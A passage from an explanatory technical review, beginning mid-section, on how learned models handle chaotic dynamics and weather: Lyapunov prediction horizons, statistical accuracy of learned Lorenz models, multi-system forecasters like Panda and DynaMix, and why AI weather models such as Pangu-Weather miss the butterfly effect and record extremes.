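In their chess experiment, they trained transformers on game records that put either the moves or the final board first. Putting the board first raised both loss and epiplexity, presumably because it is harder to infer the moves from the board than the board from the moves. After further training on two new tasks, the board-first network did about as well as the other at solving puzzles and better at judging which side was ahead. However, the judging task also presented the board first, so the familiar format may explain part of the advantage.

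Measured epiplexity was also higher in web text than in chess games, and lowest in small greyscale images, where over 99% of the information was random to the networks. This fits the observation that training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images, but many other differences between text and images could also explain the wider benefit.

Researchers do not yet use the term "epiplexity" consistently. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses it for both the description-length measure and the mutual information between an agent's internal state and its environment. The two can differ greatly. An agent that memorised a million random bits from its environment would have a million bits of mutual information with that environment, but the description-length epiplexity of those bits would be close to zero.

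## How long do learned models of chaotic systems stay accurate?

A learned model of a chaotic system can follow the true trajectory only for a limited time, because small errors in the starting values and in the model grow exponentially. An irreducible process, by contrast, is hard to predict because of the computation required. A model that no longer follows the trajectory can still correctly predict how often the system visits each state, so trajectory accuracy and long-run statistics need separate tests.

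### The Lyapunov exponent and the prediction horizon

The Lyapunov exponent λ is the average rate at which a small error grows. If two copies of a system start a tiny distance δ₀ apart, their distance after a time t is about

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ e^(λt)

The prediction horizon is the time at which this distance reaches Δ, the largest error we are willing to tolerate. Setting δ(t) = Δ and taking logarithms gives

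t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

The usual test case is the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere that Edward Lorenz published in 1963. Its three variables change according to

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

and its trajectory loops around one of two centres, switching between them at irregular times. Magri, Novoa and Özalp (2026), in *Prediction of chaotic dynamics from data*, describe a simple way to measure λ for such a system:

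1. Run a simulation until its statistics stop changing.
2. Copy the state and shift the copy by a tiny random amount.
3. Run both and plot the logarithm of the distance between them.
4. Measure the slope of the part that rises in a straight line.

This gave an average of 0.93 for the Lorenz system over ten random shifts, and a more careful method gave 0.905. The formula gives the following horizons for λ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1.

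| Starting error | Horizon in time units | Horizon in multiples of 1/λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.01 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 0.001 | 7.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.000001 | 15.4 | 13.8 |

Measuring the starting value ten times more precisely keeps the prediction accurate for only about 2.6 more time units. The error grows by a factor of about 2.5 per time unit, so the prediction loses 1.3 bits of precision in each one. A starting value known to one part in a million has about 20 bits of precision, which last 15 time units.

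The formula describes only a perfect model with a slightly wrong starting point. A learned model also makes a new error at every step, and each of these grows too. Suppose a model of the Lorenz system starts from the exact state, takes steps of 0.01 time units and makes an error of one millionth at each step. If the errors all point the same way, they add up to an error of about 1 after 10 time units. Without growth, these roughly 1,000 errors would add up to only 0.001.

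The formula also assumes that the error stays small and grows at a single average rate. In practice, errors grow faster in some states than in others. In systems with many scales, such as the weather, the growth rate also depends on the size of the error.

To compare different systems, researchers measure horizons in Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is 1/λ, or about 1.1 time units for the Lorenz system. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* (2026) states that chaotic systems typically become unpredictable in practice after three to five Lyapunov times. By the formula, this corresponds to starting errors of 5% to 0.7% of the tolerance. The range is therefore a rule of thumb based on how precise forecasts usually are, and a more precise model and measurement can extend the horizon.

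### Why statistics can be predictable when trajectories are not

The states that a system settles into over time form its attractor. A chaotic system never repeats itself exactly, but it may spend a fixed share of its time in each part of the attractor.

The map x → 4x(1 − x) from an earlier section shows why. If x = sin²θ, each step doubles the angle θ. Suppose we start a million copies with their angles spread evenly around a circle. Doubling keeps the angles evenly spread, so the distribution of x stays the same after every step. A distribution that the motion leaves unchanged is called an invariant measure. In this one, about 20% of the copies have x below 0.1, another 20% above 0.9, and only 6% between 0.45 and 0.55.

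The map is also ergodic, which means that in the long run almost every trajectory spends the same share of its time in each region as the million copies do. A small error in the starting value changes when x falls below 0.1, but x will still be below 0.1 about 20% of the time.

A trajectory that starts at exactly 0.75 is one exception. It stays there forever, because 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.75, so it follows the rule perfectly but has the wrong statistics. A random starting point has zero probability of being any such exception. The invariant measure that typical starting points lead to is called the physical measure.

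Researchers test a model's statistics by running it for much longer than the prediction horizon and comparing the states it visits with those of the true system. *Physics is the Best Teacher* (2026), for example, starts from 500 states and runs each for 50 Lyapunov times. It drops the first five Lyapunov times of the reference runs and compares two sets of 450,000 states. This comparison does not measure whether the model and the system were in the same state at the same time.

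### Models with small errors and wrong statistics

Ergodicity protects the statistics from errors in the starting state, but a learned model also follows a slightly different rule from the true system, and that rule can have a different invariant measure. In *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024) trained networks on 10,000 points from the Lorenz system. One network predicted how the state was changing with an average error below 5% on 8,000 test points, yet its long trajectories looked nothing like the true system's.

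They then trained the networks to match derivatives as well. The Jacobian of a rule is a table of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each variable now on each variable at the next step. Writing F for the true rule, F̂ for the learned one and J for the Jacobian, the new loss was

|F̂(x) − F(x)|² + c |J_F̂(x) − J_F(x)|²

where c sets the weight of the second term. Park and colleagues compared the resulting distributions using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the states in one distribution to turn it into the other. For scale, the Lorenz attractor is about 40 units wide.

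| Type of network | Trained on values only | Trained on values and derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 18.97 | 0.68 |
| Residual | 1.36 | 0.14 |
| With Fourier layers | 10.54 | 1.31 |

A system with three variables has three Lyapunov exponents, one for each independent direction of error. In the Lorenz system, the first is positive and measures how fast nearby trajectories separate. The second is zero, because an error along the trajectory only puts the state slightly ahead or behind on the same path. The third is negative and measures how fast a state away from the attractor returns to it.

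| | First exponent | Second exponent | Third exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| True system | 0.90 | 0 | −14.52 |
| Trained on values only | 0.87 | 0.01 | −4.82 |
| Trained on values and derivatives | 0.88 | 0.00 | −14.54 |

The network trained on values alone got the first exponent nearly right, so measuring how fast its errors grow would not have revealed a problem. But its states return to the attractor far too slowly. In 0.1 time units, a small deviation from the attractor shrinks to 23% of its original size in the true system, but only to 62% in the model.

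A small error in a function's values does not limit the error in its derivatives. If we add 0.001 × sin(1000x) to a function, its value changes by at most 0.001, but its slope changes by up to 1. Lyapunov exponents depend on the derivatives along a trajectory, so a model's exponents can be wrong even when every one-step prediction is accurate.

Training on derivatives also gave a large advantage in a system with 127 variables. The best network trained this way matched more than half of the first 64 exponents to within 10%, while the best network trained on values alone matched two.

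The method needs the true derivatives, which take a lot of computation to estimate for large systems and aren't directly recorded in measurements. Training on rollouts of several steps is a partial substitute, because the derivatives determine how an early error affects later steps. With rollouts of 50 steps, the third exponent improved to about −10 or −11. The distributions were also closer to the true one than with one-step training, but not as close as with training on the derivatives.

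A model that reproduces a system's statistics hasn't necessarily learned the rule behind them, either. Park and colleagues also trained a generative model with a random component. It reproduced the distribution of Lorenz states well, but its third Lyapunov exponent was about −11.9, and it described poorly how the state changes.

### A condition for correct statistics

Park and colleagues also prove a condition under which a learned model must have nearly the right statistics. It uses the idea of shadowing. A true trajectory shadows a model's trajectory if it stays close to it at every step, usually after starting from a slightly different state. The argument has three parts:

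1. The model's values and derivatives are close to the true ones at every state that the model itself visits.
2. If the true system is uniformly hyperbolic, meaning that small errors grow or shrink at guaranteed rates everywhere on the attractor, some true trajectory then shadows the model's. The two have nearly the same long-run averages.
3. If this true trajectory is also typical, its averages are those of the physical measure, so the model's are nearly right too.

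The third part is an assumption, and the map x → 4x(1 − x) shows why it is necessary. A model that stayed at 0.75 forever would match a true orbit exactly, because 0.75 is a fixed point of the map, but its statistics would differ from those of a typical orbit.

Park and colleagues found a likely case of this in a "plucked" tent map, a one-dimensional map whose graph is a peak with extra kinks. The map's true exponent was 0.32. A network trained with derivatives fitted the map well, but its exponent was 0.50, only slightly better than the 0.58 of a network trained without them.

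The theorem is more useful as an explanation than as a test. An ordinary test set cannot establish the first part, because it contains only states that the true system visits, and the model may drift to others. Most of the systems in the experiments, including the Lorenz system, are not uniformly hyperbolic, so the good results on them suggest that derivatives help in more cases than the proof covers.

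### Models trained across many systems

Researchers have recently trained single models on many chaotic systems. Such a model takes a record of an unfamiliar system and predicts how it continues, without further training.

In *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) produced about 20,000 new chaotic systems from 129 known ones by changing their parameters and coupling them in pairs. They trained a transformer with 21 million parameters, also called Panda, and tested it on 9,300 systems that had no ancestors in the training set. The variety of systems mattered more than the number of trajectories of each. With the total amount of data fixed, error on new systems fell as the training set went from 128 trajectories of each of 156 systems to one trajectory of each of 20,000.

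They compared Panda with Chronos, a general time-series model, after training Chronos further on the same chaotic systems. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions of states. This is the extra code length from using the predicted distribution in place of the true one, and it is zero when the two match.

| Steps forecast | Panda | Chronos with further training |
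|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.93 | 4.72 |
| 1,024 | 4.72 | 5.09 |
| 2,048 | 5.63 | 5.62 |
| 3,584 | 6.39 | 6.05 |

Panda was better at first but lost its lead at about 2,000 steps, though it stayed ahead on a second measure, which compares the frequencies in the signals. Lai and colleagues report that on long enough forecasts, Panda and most similar transformers drift towards the average state. Training for short-term accuracy can encourage this drift, because once a model can no longer track the trajectory, predicting the average of all possible states gives the smallest expected squared error, even if the system rarely visits that state.

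Chronos avoids the drift by copying pieces of its input, which researchers call context parroting. The copied states come from the true system, so their distribution can look right. The Lyapunov exponent can reveal the copying, because errors don't grow exponentially in a repeating pattern. Hemmer and Durstewitz (2025), in *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics*, measured an exponent of 0.02 for Chronos's forecasts of the Lorenz system and, by the same method, 0.87 for the true system.

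Hemmer and Durstewitz's own model, DynaMix, had an exponent of 0.96. It combines several small recurrent networks, has about 10,000 parameters and was trained on only 34 systems. On 54 test systems, it reproduced long-run statistics significantly better than Panda and Chronos, and its ten-step forecasts were about as good as the best of theirs. Hemmer and Durstewitz attribute the difference partly to DynaMix's training, in which it generates long stretches of a trajectory, with occasional corrections from the data that stop errors from growing out of control.

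DynaMix and Panda differ in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the effect of training, but *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026) trained one small model in two ways. The version trained to reproduce long-run behaviour matched the shape of the attractors better and alone recovered the true systems' chaos. The version trained to predict ahead had smaller errors at intermediate horizons. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) combined the two aims in *ChaosNexus* by adding a penalty for differences between the predicted and true distributions of states to the usual forecasting loss.

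Learned models can still follow the trajectory of a chaotic system only for a short time. *Is Flow Matching Just Trajectory Replay for Sequential Data?* tested forecasts on 135 chaotic systems under a fairly strict error threshold. The best method had an average valid prediction time just above 1, presumably in Lyapunov times, the usual unit, and none of the trained models compared did as well. *Position* (2026) advises great care with any claim to forecast noisy chaotic systems beyond one Lyapunov time. Noise equal to 10% of the error tolerance would limit the horizon to 2.3 Lyapunov times even with a perfect model.

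### Parts of the state space that training never visited

Some systems have more than one attractor. The starting states that lead to a given attractor form its basin, and a trajectory that begins in one basin never enters another unless something disturbs it. A long record from one basin may therefore contain no direct evidence of the others.

Consider a ball with friction in a landscape with two valleys, at x = −1 and x = 1, where the force on the ball is x − x³. Let u = x + 1 be the distance from the bottom of the left valley. The force is then

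−2u + 3u² − u³

If the ball stays within 0.1 of the bottom of the left valley, the formula −2u + 3u² matches the force to within 1%. At the bottom of the right valley, where u = 2 and the true force is zero, the same formula gives a force of 8. A model that used it would predict motion in the left valley well, but would wrongly predict that a ball in the right valley goes off to infinity.

In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) tested three common methods on a system of this kind, the Duffing oscillator. They trained each method 50 times on four trajectories from one basin. The models reproduced the dynamics in that basin but failed to generalise to the other attractor. Adding more data from the same basin did not help, but including data from both basins quickly did.

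They also prove that when the allowed models are flexible enough, infinitely many of them fit one basin perfectly and are wrong about the rest. This holds for any loss, so including derivatives in the loss would not solve the problem. But if the researcher already knows which terms the equations may contain, a single trajectory is usually enough to determine the equations everywhere. In the example of the ball, the researcher would know that the force may include a cubic term.

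Further training on one basin can make a model less accurate in another that it had already learned. Göring and colleagues took models that reproduced both basins of the Duffing oscillator and trained them further on only one. Error in that basin hardly changed, but error in the other rose about 20-fold. The Duffing oscillator was not chaotic in these tests, but they report the same problem in Lorenz-96, a larger system that is chaotic.

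Liu, Zhao and colleagues cite work by Norton and others in which a type of recurrent network generalised to unvisited basins. It was trained on trajectories that had not yet settled down, which cover more of the state space than settled ones. This is consistent with the theorem, which says that a good fit to one basin cannot guarantee success elsewhere. Training on many systems may also supply useful prior knowledge. DynaMix correctly forecast a simple chemical oscillator from starting points outside the record it received, but these led to the same cycle and so did not test a second attractor.

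A system can also change its behaviour altogether. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda and a newer version of Chronos on a simulated food chain that can collapse. Panda's forecasts were accurate for several cycles but not in the long run, and neither model predicted the collapse.

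## What do AI weather models gain and lose by leaving out detail?

AI weather models learn to forecast from records of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics. The records leave out much detail, including individual clouds and gusts, so the models can learn only a coarse description of the atmosphere. They still produce some of the most accurate forecasts available, but very small errors grow much more slowly in them than in detailed physical simulations.

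Most of these models learn from ERA5, a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather) from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ECMWF produced it by repeatedly correcting a physics-based model with past observations. Pangu-Weather, an early and widely studied AI model, describes the atmosphere by its temperature, humidity, wind and the height of pressure surfaces at 13 levels, plus four surface variables. Its grid has about a million points, so one state contains about 72 million numbers. The model still has no variable for rain or cloud water, and it omits anything smaller than the grid spacing of about 28 km.

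The network takes the state of the atmosphere at one time and predicts the state a fixed interval later. Pangu-Weather has separate networks for steps of 1, 3, 6 and 24 hours, each trained to reduce its average error over a single step. A ten-day forecast with the 24-hour network is a rollout of ten steps, each starting from the previous prediction.

*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) cites evaluations in which AI models beat the best physics-based forecasts up to ten days ahead on standard measures of error. Once trained, the AI models also run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster. Selz (2023) compared Pangu-Weather, an AI model, with ICON, a German physics-based model, on one date in June 2021. Both models' three-day forecasts of high-altitude wind had typical errors of 4.6 to 4.9 metres per second. Five Pangu-Weather forecasts took 16 hours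 of processor time, while five ICON forecasts on a similar grid took 2,900 hours.

These scores give little weight to fine detail. Pangu-Weather's forecasts contained too little energy in motions less than about 500 km across, while ICON, on a similar grid, lost energy only in motions less than about 200 km across. Chen and colleagues also cite evidence that AI models that give a single forecast tend to underestimate extreme wind and rain.

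### The strict butterfly effect

In the Lorenz system of the previous section, each tenfold improvement in the starting measurement extends the accurate forecast by the same amount of time. In the atmosphere, each improvement adds less time than the one before, because small motions change faster than large ones. An error in a single storm cloud can grow within hours and then spread to the larger motions around it.

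Suppose that errors take four days to spread from motions 500 km across to motions 1,000 km across, and that each earlier doubling in size takes half as long as the one after it.

| Size of the motions where errors begin | Days until errors reach 1,000 km |
|---|---|
| 500 km | 4 |
| 250 km | 6 |
| 125 km | 7 |
| 62.5 km | 7.5 |
| about 1 km | 7.99 |

Better measurements can never extend this forecast beyond eight days. Strictly speaking, the butterfly effect is a finite limit of this kind, which remains no matter how small the initial error is. In 1969, Edward Lorenz used a simplified model of turbulence to estimate that even the largest weather patterns become unpredictable after about two weeks.

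Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), describe three stages that earlier simulations revealed:

1. Tiny errors grow in storms, where condensing water releases heat, and make the pattern of clouds unpredictable within 6 to 12 hours.
2. Waves and outflowing air carry the errors away from the storms.
3. The errors grow in larger and larger weather systems until they affect the whole planet.

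Today's forecasts start at the third stage because their initial errors are already large enough to affect whole weather systems. On average, the first two stages would become the main limit only if initial errors fell to 10–20% of their present size.

### Do AI models reproduce it?

An ensemble is a group of forecasts that start from slightly different states or use different random draws, and its spread is how far the forecasts differ. Selz ran ensembles of five forecasts and measured the variance of the wind across them, which we call the spread energy. In one experiment the starting states differed by as much as today's measurement errors, and in another by a thousandth of that.

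Over three days, Pangu-Weather's spread energy grew by a factor of 2.3 with the larger differences and 3.1 with the tiny ones. In ICON, run on a grid fine enough to simulate storms directly, the tiny differences made spread energy grow about 100,000-fold in the first 12 hours. After three days, Pangu-Weather's spread energy was about 100,000 times too low. A forecaster who relied on Pangu-Weather's result would wrongly expect better measurements to extend forecasts without limit.

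Selz and Craig later repeated the test with six AI models of different designs. Pangu-Weather and Aurora showed no fast initial growth. Several others did, but it came from numerical noise in the computation. FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, for example, lost their fast growth completely when they ran on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics processor. Early growth followed areas of rain in ICON, but not in any of the six AI models. From about two days onwards, spread grew at a similar rate in all the models, including ICON.

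The models differed greatly in size and design, so Selz and Craig suspected that the training data was the cause. Their main comparison used a single starting date, but the differences between ICON and the AI models were so large that the choice of date probably doesn't explain them.

### Predicting the past

In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) investigated the training data partly by training pairs of networks with the same design and data. One network in each pair learned to predict the next state, and the other learned to predict the previous one, which the researchers call backcasting.

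The measure of skill was the correlation between the predicted and actual departures from normal conditions for the time of year. By convention, a forecast is skilful while this correlation stays above 0.6. Networks trained on ERA5 skilfully predicted the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface, about 5.5 km up, for 9.1 days forwards and 6.5 days backwards.

A physics-based model cannot do this by running its equations in reverse. Suppose a ripple of temperature along a metal bar halves in height every hour as heat spreads out. In reverse, it doubles every hour, and so does any rounding error with the same shape. An error of one part in 10¹⁶ would grow to the size of the original ripple in about 53 hours. Ripples a tenth as wide fade 100 times as fast, so an error of that width would take only about 32 minutes. Friction and mixing in the atmosphere cause the same problem, and errors in the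 smallest motions ruin the calculation first.

The networks avoid the problem because they estimate the most likely earlier state instead of reversing the equations, and their training data contain only states that the atmosphere reaches. To see why this helps, suppose that each day's temperature anomaly is 0.9 times the previous day's plus a random amount from a bell curve. Without the random part, we would divide today's anomaly by 0.9 to find yesterday's, and doing this for 50 days would multiply any error by nearly 200. With the random part, the best estimate of yesterday's anomaly is 0.9 times today's, the same as the best estimate of tomorrow's. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that weather data with the small scales removed resemble this random process, because the missing motions act partly like random disturbances.

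Some irreversibility remains. For networks trained on ERA5, forecasts of the 500 hPa surface stayed skilful about 1.4 times as long as backcasts, and 1.5 times as long in the tropics, where storms and heating are stronger. The ratio was between 1.6 and 1.9 for networks trained on PlaSim, a simplified climate model. PlaSim runs without observations, so successful backcasting does not depend on the corrections that observations make to a reanalysis. None of the networks reproduced the butterfly effect in either direction.

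### Adding the missing detail

Hassanzadeh and colleagues next used a system in which they could supply all the detail, the two-scale Lorenz 96 system. It has eight slow variables Xᵢ, which stand for large weather patterns, and 32 fast variables Yᵢⱼ for each of them. With their settings, the slow variables follow

dXᵢ/dt = Xᵢ₋₁(Xᵢ₊₁ − Xᵢ₋₂) − Xᵢ + 20 − (Yᵢ₁ + … + Yᵢ₃₂)

They trained 12 networks, half to forecast and half to backcast. Some received only the slow variables, and others received all 264. They also varied the time step, from the one in their numerical simulation to ten times that length. The table compares the two extremes.

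| | Slow variables only, long steps | All variables, short steps |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of tiny errors in the slow variables (true system: 21.9) | 2.8 | 26.8 |
| Relative size of forecast errors | 1 | about 7 |
| Growth of spread | Same rate for all small differences | Faster for smaller differences |
| Backcasts | Skilful | Break down quickly |

The network with all 264 variables behaved much more like the true system but forecast the slow variables much worse. Extra information cannot hurt an ideal predictor, which would do better with all the variables because together they determine the future exactly. But a trained network makes a small error at every step, and access to the fast variables lets these errors grow quickly.

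Some of the disadvantage of the network with all the variables could come from a poorer fit rather than from fast error growth. With the shortest time step, its one-step error in the slow variables was 0.038, about seven times the 0.0056 of the network that had only those variables. It had to predict 264 numbers instead of 8 with hidden layers of the same size. A larger network or different training might improve the fit.

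The official Pangu-Weather networks showed a similar trade-off. All four learned from ERA5 on the same grid, but with different time steps. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one continuously, the 24-hour network stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour network for only 2.0. The 1-hour network's spread also grew faster from smaller starting differences, and its errors extended from small scales to large ones.

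This is weaker evidence than the Lorenz 96 result. The 1-hour network takes 24 times as many steps to cover the same period, so its errors have more chances to accumulate. It also produced more variation at the smallest scales than ERA5 contains, and some of its growth near the poles came from instability. The early growth did not consistently follow areas of rain. Hassanzadeh and colleagues call the behaviour "butterfly-like" and do not claim it is the real butterfly effect.

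### Why coarse training data can improve a forecast

A coarse description can work for Lorenz 96 because the fast variables affect each slow one only through their sum. A network given only the slow variables can learn what this sum usually is for each slow state, without tracking the 32 fast variables in it. The slow variables can then be approximately predicted from their own values alone, and errors in this description grow about eight times more slowly than in the full system.

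Hassanzadeh and colleagues propose that AI weather models learn the average effect of clouds and turbulence on large weather systems, but do not simulate the small motions that make errors grow quickly. Physics-based models also approximate processes too small for their grids, using formulas that scientists have designed. These formulas are a major source of error. A finer grid can reduce that error because the model simulates more of the processes directly, but it also introduces more of the motions that make errors grow quickly, and the gains in large-scale accuracy diminish.

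Slower error growth could also help explain why AI models need so little data. An older forecasting method was to find a past state that closely matched today's and use what happened next as the forecast. By one estimate, this would need about 10³⁰ years of records, while AI models use about 40. Hassanzadeh and colleagues accept that the learning method matters too, because a neural network can interpolate between past states instead of needing a close match.

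A rival explanation is that the training objective causes the loss of detail. If a weather front could end up 100 km to the north or 100 km to the south, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the two, which is a weaker, blurred front. A network that learns such averages (conditional means) smooths out the small features where the butterfly effect begins.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues object that all their Lorenz 96 networks minimised squared error, yet those given complete data showed butterfly-like growth. The experiment doesn't fully separate the two accounts, because a complete state has only one possible next state, which leaves the network nothing to average. Removing detail makes several next states possible, and a network minimising squared error then averages them into a blur. Diffusion models are better evidence against the rival account, because they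 generate sharp samples instead of averages and still lack the butterfly effect.

Selz had suggested another cause, that a reanalysis is never close enough to the true atmosphere for a network to learn how tiny errors grow. But networks trained on coarse data from PlaSim and Lorenz 96, which contain no observation errors, also failed to reproduce the butterfly effect. Missing detail is therefore enough to remove it, although errors in the reanalysis may contribute to its absence from real weather models.

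### Weather without precedent

An average over ordinary days reveals little about extremes that are physically possible but absent from the training data, which researchers call grey swans. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained versions of FourCastNet on ERA5 with and without tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, then tested them on storms of Category 5, the strongest class. All versions were similarly accurate for global weather, but the one trained only on weaker cyclones could not forecast Category 5 storms accurately.

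When Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones in only one ocean basin from the training data, the network kept some skill there. It had apparently learned from strong storms in other oceans, which they call translocation. The AI model GraphCast predicted Dubai's record rainfall of April 2024 eight days ahead, and in a later paper they attributed this success to translocation too. The storm brought about twice as much rain as any in the region's training data, but the data included comparable storms elsewhere, so the forecast is not evidence that a model can extrapolate from weak events to stronger ones.

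In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared several AI models with ECMWF's physics-based model. The AI models had larger errors than ECMWF's for record heat, cold and wind at nearly all forecast lengths. They tended to forecast temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin.

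Coarse data may contribute to these failures, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues leave this question open. In the cyclone experiment, all versions of FourCastNet had the same resolution and differed only in which storms their training data included. A lack of examples was therefore enough to cause the failure, and finer data without stronger storms might not correct it.

### What an ensemble's spread can show

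Forecasters use spread to judge how confident to be. When Selz started Pangu-Weather from differences the size of today's measurement errors, its spread after three days was about 27% smaller than ICON's (1.9 times lower in energy). Most of the shortfall arose on the first day, when the network smoothed out small features. After that, growth in large weather systems looked realistic, and the two models' maps of where forecasts were least certain roughly matched, with a correlation of 0.56. When the forecasts started from the tiny differences, the correlation was only about 0.05.

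Newer AI models learn to produce an ensemble directly. Some train on a score that rewards suitable spread:

average distance from the outcome − ½ × average distance between two random forecasts

A lower score is better. Suppose tomorrow's temperature will be either 18 °C or 22 °C with equal chance. A model that always forecasts 20 °C scores 2. One that forecasts each possible temperature half the time scores 2 − 1 = 1, so training favours the second model even though its forecasts are no closer to the outcome on average.

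Chen and colleagues compared four such models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, using 50 forecasts from each on the same June 2021 date. For patterns at least 4,000 km across, the AI models' spread matched the physics-based ensemble's after about 12 hours and then grew at a similar rate.

The results for smaller patterns are harder to interpret. At about 400 km, three of the AI models and the physics-based ensemble began with spread close to its maximum, so it had little room to grow. NeuralGCM began with less than a tenth as much spread, and it stayed below the others. The evidence for Chen and colleagues' claim that these models miss rapid small-scale growth therefore comes mainly from NeuralGCM. Selz and Craig also point out that ensembles whose members differ because of random choices inside the model don't test the butterfly effect, because those choices create differences far larger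 than a tiny initial error.

Chen and colleagues found a separate problem in how energy moved between scales. Over the five-day forecast, small motions lost energy in the physics-based ensemble but gained it in GenCast and ECMWF's AI ensemble. The total energy at each scale still looked realistic in both AI ensembles. An AI ensemble can therefore have a plausible spread without reproducing the physical process that causes it.

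Ensemble spread is most reliable for large weather systems over the next several days, when the initial errors are about the size of today's. It is less reliable in the tropics and wherever storms quickly affect the wider weather. It is also a poor guide to how much forecasts would improve with better observations, because that depends on how smaller errors grow. Even for ordinary forecasts, someone has to check the probabilities against what happened. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which three ways of creating Pangu-Weather ensembles all underestimated the uncertainty.

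The spread of an ensemble's forecasts also cannot reveal an error that they all share. If a model cannot produce a Category 5 cyclone, its ensemble will give such a storm zero probability, whether it contains 50 forecasts or 1,000.
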